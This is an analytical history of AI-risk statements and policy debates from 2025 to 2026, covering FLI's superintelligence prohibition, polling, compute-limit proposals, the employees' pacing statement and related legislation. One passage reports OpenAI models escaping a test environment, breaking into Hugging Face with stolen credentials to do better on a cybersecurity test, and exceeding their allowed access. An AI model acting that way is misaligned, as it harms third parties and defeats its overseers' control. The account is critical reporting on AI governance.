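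FLI published its 30-word statement a month later, on 22 October. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. The preamble lists several concerns, including economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties and "potential human extinction", so a signatory could support the prohibition without expecting superintelligence to kill anyone.

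In 2023, FLI had asked labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The 2025 signatories wanted an indefinite ban on developing superintelligence, but would have let companies keep training other models. Mary-Anne Williams, an Australian roboticist who had come to doubt that anyone could enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, signed the 2025 call. In an article republished by Asia Times, she stressed that it was not a pause like the one proposed in 2023, but she did not discuss enforcement.

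The intended audience had also changed. In 2023, FLI had appealed first to the labs, with governments as the fallback. Its president, Max Tegmark, now wanted to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government stepped in, according to CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now*.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had refused to sign the pause letter but signed the extinction statement and this one. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he placed the new demand between the other two. He took it to mean that, under present conditions, nobody should do anything with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. He noted that the loudest opponents thought superintelligence was years away, so by their own reckoning a reasonable prohibition would hardly affect AI development until then.

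This reading assumes that regulators could recognize the last steps before superintelligence in time to stop them. Another signatory doubted this in a comment on a forum copy of the post. The signatory argued that the prohibition should start earlier, because once a machine could match people at everything, its owner could make it superhuman just by adding hardware.

### What would count as meeting the conditions

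The first condition requires scientists to agree that superintelligence "will be done" safely, not just that a careful developer could do it safely. They would also have to judge it controllable, so a superintelligence that treated people well but that nobody could switch off would not meet the condition.

If AI researchers alone decided whether there was a consensus, many of them would be judging the risk of a technology their employers wanted to build. A vote of all scientists would include many with no relevant knowledge. An expert panel like the one Yoshua Bengio leads could make the assessment, but its members would still need to know what evidence to look for.

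*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests more specific tests. Researchers might need a record, over several years, of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They might also need to agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. It also suggests strong controls on misuse and a single development project under global monitoring.

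"Strong public buy-in" is vaguer still. It could mean a majority in opinion polls, a referendum or a vote in a legislature, and the signatories did not say how many countries it would have to cover. A superintelligence built in California could affect people in Kenya, who would have no say if only Americans voted.

### Who signed, and which laboratory leaders did not

More than 700 people had signed by the day of release, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). FLI had recruited well beyond the scientists and technologists who signed in 2023. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. So did the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama.

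Religious leaders also signed, including Paolo Benanti, who advised the pope on AI, and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical and one of Trump's earliest supporters. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* cited Moore's signature as further evidence of concern on the religious right, and disclosed that FLI gave money to its publisher. CBS News reported that FLI had included Bannon and Beck to appeal to Trump's movement while his White House was trying to loosen limits on AI. Tegmark said earlier disputes had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds".

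The new signatories gave quite different reasons in the comments that Hardin collected. Moore called building superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained of AI that would "groom our kids" and make money from advertising. The signatories nonetheless agreed on a policy, at least in outline, whereas those who signed the extinction statement had shared a fear but disagreed about policy. Some had avoided earlier campaigns, including two research funders who explained their decision to sign in Continuations' *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*.

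Tegmark wrote to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers but did not expect them to sign. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who had signed the extinction statement, did not sign this one. Neither did Elon Musk, the best-known signatory of the pause letter. Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did sign, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

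A forum post, *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, argues that refusing to sign was inconsistent with what the company heads had said. Musk and Hassabis had said they would slow down if they could, and Amodei had wished for more time. A prohibition that applied to everyone would remove the competition they said prevented them from slowing down. That is a fair challenge, though wanting more time is compatible with opposing a ban of unknown length. Their companies had also raised money to pursue the superintelligence that the signatories wanted to outlaw. Tegmark was more forgiving and said he empathized with people "stuck in this race to the bottom".

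### The poll released with the statement

FLI published a poll to show that the public agreed. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), groups the answers about "superhuman AI" as follows:

| Position on superhuman AI | Share of adults |
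|---|---|
| Never develop it, or only after confirming that it is controllable and safe | 64% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 16% |

Transformer split the first group into 30 percent who said "never" and 34 percent who wanted confirmation first. The 30 percent went further than FLI's signatories, who had left open the possibility of building superintelligence one day.

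In Hardin's release, Tegmark summed up the poll by saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure counts everyone except the 5 percent who wanted development "as quickly as possible", so it includes people who were unsure and about 11 percent who were happy to leave superhuman AI to normal business processes. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) also describes the 5 percent as the only supporters of the status quo. But "normal business processes" seems at least as good a description of how companies were developing AI in 2025.

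The wording of the questions probably affected the answers. Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI, which said that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that proponents expected "enormous benefits", and that critics warned of "extreme risks". They then rated reasons for and against developing it. Sixty-seven percent thought that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to go ahead, and 66 percent thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to. The description and the reasons were reasonably balanced, but few people think about extinction unprompted. If the questions came in the same order as in the report, respondents had just considered it when they gave their overall view.

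Offering respondents confirmed safety is a bigger problem, because hardly anyone wants an unsafe product. Choosing that option doesn't show that a person would support a legal ban, especially one with drawbacks.

Respondents also tended to approve of whatever approach the pollsters suggested. When asked about each approach separately, 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development, 64 percent supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe, and at least 64 percent supported regulating AI "like software." At least 28 percent must have supported both the pause and regulating AI like software, even though companies can usually release software without anyone's approval. The poll is therefore poor evidence of which policy Americans wanted, though it is good evidence that they were wary of superhuman AI.

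Bryson Gillette also found that 72 percent of people who did well on a quiz about AI's abilities opposed development under current conditions, against 49 percent of those who did poorly. The result is partly circular, because the quiz gave points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, which people who had been following the warnings would know. Adults who wanted development to continue were more likely than others to call their own knowledge of AI advanced or expert.

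### Objections and replies

The most persistent critic was Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Mowshowitz reports his objection that any practical version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". The writer Scott Alexander defended establishing first that people care and working out specific plans later. Tegmark added that campaigners had called for a ban on child labor without defining "child" or "labor". Ball answered that restricting child labor is far easier to put into practice.

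That November, Ball and Tegmark continued the argument in Shapira's podcast debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball said a law would have to define superintelligence and would end up banning useful things. He imagined a system that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and was better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by about 2030 and didn't think it would pose the dangers Tegmark feared.

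Tegmark replied that the law need not mention superintelligence. A regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could name the harms that society would not accept, and a company would have to convince independent experts that its system was unlikely to cause them. He cited the example of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, which he said had injured more than 100,000 American babies. The drug actually harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. Very few were in the United States because the FDA had refused to approve it, which supports his argument better than the figure he gave.

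Ball pointed out that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system rather than a ban. Licensing may be easier to write into law, but it is not quite what the signatories asked for, because a regulator could license a superintelligence on expert advice without public buy-in.

Ball opposed licensing too. He expected that industries threatened by AI would use the regulator to block it, for instance by demanding proof that a model would not eliminate jobs. He preferred to let courts deal with harm and let standards develop from experience, perhaps over a decade or more. But he conceded that lawsuits are little use against a disaster too costly for any company to pay for. Tegmark had the better argument on this point when he asked whom a company would pay "if we're all extinct".

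Ball also objected that a prohibition would concentrate power. He argued that researchers could not find out whether superintelligence was safe without building at least large parts of it, so some authorized group would have to do the work. That group would have a monopoly, possibly a global one. In reply to Alexander, he said that he would have stayed silent if the text had said "we shouldn't do this ever". His concern was the exception for proven safety. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he had assumed the exception was there to win over people like Ball.

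The single monitored project in *An International Agreement* is the kind of arrangement Ball feared. *An International Agreement* argues that having no prohibition would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people would then control the first superintelligence. Neither side has shown how to avoid concentrating power if someone builds it.

A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology had ever met the two conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to stop AI more or less forever. The poll suggests that public buy-in may be possible. If scientists confirmed that superintelligence was safe, the 34 percent of American adults waiting for that could join the 16 percent who already favored development, making half before counting the ambiguous group. The scientific condition looks harder to meet. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and thought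 the realistic aim was to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Whether a prohibition would ever end therefore depends on how much remaining risk scientists would tolerate.

Whether people want to live with a machine is a different question from whether it is controllable, and scientists have no special authority on it. The public condition therefore leaves room for voters to reject something that experts have found safe, though this could look like a vote on science. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, complained that AI developers had not been "asking humanity if this is OK".

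Ball also raised the familiar worry that slowing down while rivals did not would be very damaging. Tristan Harris, a technology campaigner, had already addressed this worry when he signed the statement in October. He repeated FLI's answer from 2023, that nobody wins by building something they cannot control, and cited the agreement between the United States and China on nuclear weapons as evidence that they could cooperate. That agreement is a modest precedent, since neither country had to give up a technology it was spending billions to develop.

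The famous signatories attracted a lot of the attention. AFP put "Celebrities" first in its headline, and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) ran pictures of Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Bannon. Their signatures have some bearing on public buy-in, where a musician's opinion counts as much as a computer scientist's, but they are no evidence about whether anyone can control superintelligence.

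Other critics repeated complaints from 2023. Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition* reported the magazine Futurism's objection that AI can cause chaos without becoming superintelligent. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) called the proposed ban futile and potentially dangerous.

### What a prohibition would involve

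*An International Agreement* sets out to describe what the signatories' prohibition could look like in practice. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the computation anyone could use to train a model:

- Below 10²² operations, developers would need no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would need approval and monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal.

The upper limit is about a twentieth of the computation that Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4. The pause letter had asked labs not to go beyond GPT-4, so this version of the 2025 prohibition would be far stricter than the pause, and it could last for decades. It is also hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's view that a reasonable prohibition would barely affect AI for years. The paper justifies the low limit on the grounds that nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model,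 and that governments must halt development before someone trains one.

Inspectors would need to find the world's AI chips and check how they were being used. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Existing models could stay in use. The coalition would begin with sanctions against violators and could escalate to disrupting their work in other ways.

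As with the pause letter, better training methods would gradually undermine a fixed limit on computation. The paper cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, it falls to a hundredth in a little over four years:

3^4.2 ≈ 100

A developer could then use 10²² operations, without approval, to train a model as capable as one that had needed 10²⁴ at the start. The coalition would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. It would use interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers to check on the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do this research.

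The paper admits that the plan would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. It also admits that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to it. Its case depends on the claim that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify these drawbacks. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller, or that the controls would fail, has good reason to reject the plan. But the paper does answer the complaint that nobody had explained how to enforce a prohibition, and it shows why the signatories might have preferred to leave out the details.

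### What governments and companies did next

The White House was hostile. The week before the statement came out, David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the statement a "Stop AI" letter, although he did not expect even human-level AI any time soon. No government adopted the prohibition in the months that followed.

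The AI companies continued as before. The Center for AI Safety newsletter that covered the statement also reported that Anthropic was expanding its computing capacity to a million of Google's AI chips, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. In his November debate with Ball, Tegmark complained that Altman had recently been "so excited about building automated AI researchers".

The red lines campaign got further with diplomats, but the result was mostly meetings. By its own account, it held six workshops in five countries within six months and engaged diplomats from more than twenty. In July 2026, delegates from 163 countries attended the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. IISD reported that António Guterres named red lines there as one of four priorities. But at a human rights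 session that month, less than six months before the deadline, participants still wanted a shared understanding of what a red line is, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*.

Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed the need for guardrails on AI at a summit in 2026, according to the red lines campaign. Their discussion fell far short of the coalition that *An International Agreement* describes.

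In July 2026, Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group thought people could slow superintelligence down enough to prepare for it, but not prevent it.

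## Statements from coalitions and AI company staff, March to August 2026

Two groups published appeals about AI between March and August 2026. A coalition of unions, religious groups and campaigners endorsed a long list of principles, few of them about extinction. Employees of the leading AI companies then asked the US government only for help in building the means to slow AI development.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

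The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on 4 March. Its supporters had drafted it in a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). Dawn reported that Max Tegmark, FLI's chair, helped coordinate the project.

The 33 principles cover human control, concentrated power, childhood and family life, personal liberty, and the liability of AI companies. Among other things, the signatories wanted labels on AI-generated content, tests of whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

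The declaration does not use the word "extinction", but two of its principles are closely related to the subject. One would forbid AI systems designed so that they can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. The other repeats FLI's October 2025 demand to prohibit superintelligence until two conditions are met, but slightly changes one of them. The 2025 version required scientists to agree that superintelligence "will be done" safely and controllably, while the declaration requires them to agree only that it "can be done" that way. A scientist who thought a careful developer could succeed, but expected the real developers to be careless, could agree to the declaration's wording but not the 2025 wording.

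More than 40 organizations had signed the declaration by the time the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* covered it, and the total later reached 313. Signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the consumer group Public Citizen. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, supported "the spirit" of the principles and added eight demands of its own, mostly about workers' rights. Because there is much else in the text to agree with, an endorsement from a union or a religious group is weak evidence that its leaders fear extinction.

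### The weeks before the pacing statement

Anthropic and OpenAI had already made proposals much like the one their employees signed in July. On 4 June Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt the development of advanced AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Philstar (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying the industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal. The following week Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

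On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked other companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how two models, one of them unreleased, found an unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet. They used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to do better on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

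*Pacing the Frontier* came out a week later. It does not mention the breach, and the idea had already appeared in the June proposals. But the breach probably made people more willing to sign, and it illustrated the danger they described. A company that lets AI design its next model has to give that AI access to the company's computers, and OpenAI had just failed to keep two models inside a test. David Krueger, who started the 2023 extinction statement, told Nolan that it was "insane" to hand over the controls to a system that "isn't clearly aligned".

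### What the employees argued and asked for

The signatories wrote that the leading AI companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". They said it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but that AI abilities might develop faster than people could understand or control them. Society might then need to buy time to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. They argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for a coordinated slowdown do not exist. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

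Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. To see why it matters whether the comparison is right, suppose that two companies each score 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, and that a company that slows down alone scores 0.

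- If racing against a slower rival scores 4, each company will race even when it is certain that the other has slowed down. Only a penalty would change its mind.
- If racing against a slower rival scores 2, perhaps because the winner fears losing control of what it builds, each company would rather slow down as long as the other does. It needs only reliable proof.

Inspections would be enough in the second case, but the first also requires someone with the power to punish. The signatories asked for "technical and governance tools", which could cover either case.

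Some news reports made the request sound stronger than it was. The headline and first sentence of the CNN story that ABC11 carried are both misleading. The first sentence says that staff "urged the US government to slow the pace" of AI development, but the next sentence gives the actual request. Nolan's headline is more accurate, referring to help with "an AI slowdown plan", and her article explains that the signatories were not asking any company to slow down yet.

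Some signatories wanted to go further. Zvi Mowshowitz collected their comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, who had argued in 2025 against prohibiting superintelligence and had since joined OpenAI, also signed. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. His signature is good evidence that the wording worked, because he had criticized the 2025 text for omitting how a prohibition would be carried out, and this time the request was to work that out.

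### Who organized, signed and endorsed it

The employees had the support of two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, which describes itself as youth-led, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the text's language. The employees were therefore not defying their employers, as Google staff had over Project Maven in 2018.

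The list grew from 1,134 names on the first day to 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison. Nearly half of the early signatories worked at Anthropic, and some signed anonymously. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed with at least four of his co-founders. OpenAI's most senior signatories were Pachocki and the chief research officer, Mark Chen. Other signatories included Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon; and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence. According to Mowshowitz, the only conspicuous absence was Elon Musk's company, SpaceX (xAI).

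Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI was more cautious, writing that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The signatories of the pause letter had responded to a similar phrase of OpenAI's in 2023 by saying that the point had arrived. Meta declined to comment to CNN.

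Neither endorsement committed a company to slowing down. Altman wanted the government to have the tools and make the decision, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). But he also said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Evidently, a company can pause alone for a while when its own security is at stake, even if it will not do so for the world's benefit.

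### What tools for pacing could be

The signatories did not name any tools. The most obvious place to start is the computing power used in training, which an inspector can estimate without seeing a company's code:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40 percent of capacity for 100 days (about 8.6 million seconds), would perform:

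10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁶

That is more than three times the level at which President Biden's revoked order would have required a report.

Counting chips does not reveal what they are doing. An inspector could ask a company to declare its work, then repeat random pieces of it on trusted chips and compare the results. This requires the calculations to come out exactly the same each time, and Mowshowitz points to research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) which found that they can if the company reports enough detail. Suppose that 1 percent of the declared work is false and the inspector repeats 300 pieces. The chance of finding at least one false piece is then about 95 percent:

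1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Such a check works only on chips the inspector knows about. Philstar reported that Anthropic compared the problem to nuclear arms control but expected it to be harder, because AI training is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

Automated research adds a difficulty that did not arise with the pause letter. Much of the acceleration might come from thousands of copies of a finished model writing code and running small experiments, which a limit on the largest training runs would not restrict. Inspectors would also need to know how much computing power a company gives to its AI researchers, and companies have good reasons to keep that secret. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed, wanted to begin with more openness about training, internal use of models and the pace of progress. Tim Fist, whose comments Mowshowitz discusses, suggested that the government build its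 own ability to monitor AI and better enforce its chip export controls.

The governance tools would include a rule for when to slow down, a body to decide whether that time had come, and consequences for cheating. Ball thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Geoff Penington, another OpenAI signatory, mentioned that antitrust law is an obstacle even domestically. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products can look a lot like a cartel.

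### The rival letter on open-weight models

Four days before the pacing statement, a group of technology companies published a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), defending open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. It had 25 signatories at launch, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X, according to Fortune (2026). By 3 August more than 270 companies and organizations had signed, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and the two companies that OpenAI's agents had broken into, Hugging Face and Modal.

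The signatories argued that open weights let smaller organizations use advanced AI cheaply, increase competition and free customers from depending on one supplier. They admitted that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they wrote that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need equally capable models. They also thought that relying on a few closed models would create "single points of failure". They asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

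The argument about defenders and Mozilla's 2023 argument for public scrutiny are both weaker for weapons than for software. A defender who has the same model as someone making a biological weapon may still need months to produce a vaccine.

Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter. Three days later it published its own position, which Willison summarizes. Amodei said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but he warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks. He also wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output. The letter describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate technique.

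OpenAI backed both July texts, although each makes the other's aim harder to achieve. They do not strictly contradict each other, since one is about how fast companies develop AI and the other is about what they may share. But if a model good enough to automate AI research became available for download, anyone with enough chips could keep developing AI during a slowdown, and a government that wanted to prevent this would have to restrict such releases. The danger was realistic, because Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had reached roughly the level of the leading American models that month.

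### Too weak or self-serving

Nate Soares of MIRI made the most detailed case that the pacing statement was too weak. In a clause-by-clause commentary that Mowshowitz reproduces, he called it decent "by the standards of 2024" but said it still played down the danger. The signatories opened by saying that a much better future was possible but "not guaranteed". Soares pointed out that experts were arguing over whether the chance of AI destroying civilization was 2 to 20 percent or more than 90 percent. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, someone would close it immediately.

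Soares also doubted that security measures or oversight could contain a superintelligence that improves itself. He would have asked for the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz preferred that wording too, but thought many signatories would have rejected the word "stop". He believed the organizers had gone about as far as they could without losing important signatories.

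Soares was right about the tone, because someone reading only the statement would not learn that some signatories feared for humanity's survival. But a request for tools does not depend on the exact size of the risk, and a stronger opening would probably have had more effect on who signed than on what the government did.

A reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, whereas this letter was meant to change the policy of a government that did not want to give international bodies control over a military technology. The reader compared the signatories to the physicists who had opposed nuclear weapons. Another reader, who sometimes spoke to policymakers, replied that credible public signals give officials cover to act.

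Other critics thought the companies were seeking profit, or that any international agreement would lead to tyranny. Mowshowitz dismisses both complaints, but the first deserves more of an answer, because an agreement that held back the leading companies and the companies behind them as well would let the leaders keep their lead with government help. Still, a profit motive doesn't explain why so many employees below senior leadership signed, or why some of them wanted a ban.

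### Congress, the states and the White House

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, backed the employees on 4 August in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). He described their request accurately, then went beyond it by calling for "clear, mandatory rules of the road". He cited the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hacked real organizations.

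On 3 September, five state legislators who had sponsored frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They called on AI companies to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the companies would negotiate together and third parties could verify. The legislators called coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe, but did not want it to replace government action. The Office of Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* links their appeal to new reports on the Hugging Face breach and to GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach OpenAI's "critical" level of cybersecurity risk.

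The five legislators asked for much more than the employees had. They wanted pacing to start at once and continue until safety research had overtaken AI's growing abilities. They did not mention antitrust law, and they could not have promised the companies protection from it because it is partly federal.

Two relevant bills were already before Congress when the pacing statement appeared, so neither was a response to it. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The Office of Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents it as a response to the Hugging Face breach, but the draft in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle,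 suspend or shut them down, and would allow the secretary of homeland security to order them to do so. It would not slow the development of new systems.

The other bill, the FRONTIER Act, would establish federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI. Jay Obernolte introduced it the same day, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were drafting a safety bill by 10 September. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that her sources thought it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. But Garekar (2026) described Congress as divided in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, and major legislation as unlikely before a serious incident.

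Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks that summer to comply with the Trump administration's export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But controls on release do not stop a company from using a model internally to build the next one, which was the signatories' concern. President Trump also signed an order setting up a voluntary framework for sharing some advanced models with the government. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued against going further and put the American lead over China at only six to nine months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

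In September, the White House publicly opposed an AI slowdown after Amodei published an essay calling for one and Altman and Musk agreed with him. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported that Trump blamed "negative forces" for exaggerated warnings and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down without waiting for permission. He said their motives were not purely altruistic, because they would face enormous product liability if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack.

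Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, likewise said that a company which thought its technology unsafe could stop, according to 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. This is a fair reply to a company that fears only its own product, but it doesn't answer the employees' argument that stopping alone would leave rivals free to build the same thing. Liability doesn't explain the employees' request either, since a company could reduce its own liability without an international agreement. Kratsios also favored talks with China on avoiding shared risks, which overlaps with the international effort the employees had asked Washington to support.

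## Public warnings and a statement against Anthropic, September to December 2026

In the autumn of 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and publicly explained why, and the company's chief executive called for slower AI development. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) then organized a statement against Anthropic and published it the day before the company's shares began trading.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

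On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for roughly four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

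Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon blamed OpenAI and Anthropic for different failings. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, he wrote, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected no rival to be as responsible. The charge against Anthropic is more troubling, since a company that already understands the danger is unlikely to change course after another warning. Coxon appealed instead to other researchers, urging them to "call for different conditions".

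Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He also said that more senior employees were more concerned.

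Support also came from outside the company. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

The three men who backed Coxon did not all make his claim. Coxon had described what developers thought could happen by 2030. Hubinger gave his own estimate for a longer period, and The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* notes that he considered today's models low risk. He worried about future AI that repeatedly improves itself. Christiano's quote is about a loss of control, which people might survive, although the headline above it refers to extinction.

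A Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026). The phrase presumably means alarm that feeds on itself, which may describe how the week's news spread but does not identify any error by the researchers.

### A personal warning compared with a signed statement

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). Constantin cites a later count of 150 million views, which can overstate the number of readers because one person can scroll past the same post several times. Still, in *AISN #81*, the CAIS newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) described a surge of public attention to AI risk after the post, which grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

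Organizers of statements collect long lists of names partly because a single author can easily be unrepresentative. Coxon was a single author, but he had made a claim about his colleagues' beliefs, which was easier to check than the chance of extinction. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that people at Anthropic really feared extinction. However, they were only two of more than 5,000 employees, and people who agree with a famous post have more reason to reply than those who think it overblown.

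People who sign statements usually give up little by doing so. The chief executives who signed the extinction statement in 2023 kept their jobs, their shares and their plans. Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from pushing up the company's valuation, which was reportedly heading toward $2 trillion. The size of his grant is not public, but few people would give up shares in such a company for a warning they did not believe. His decision is good evidence that he was sincere but no evidence that he was right, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

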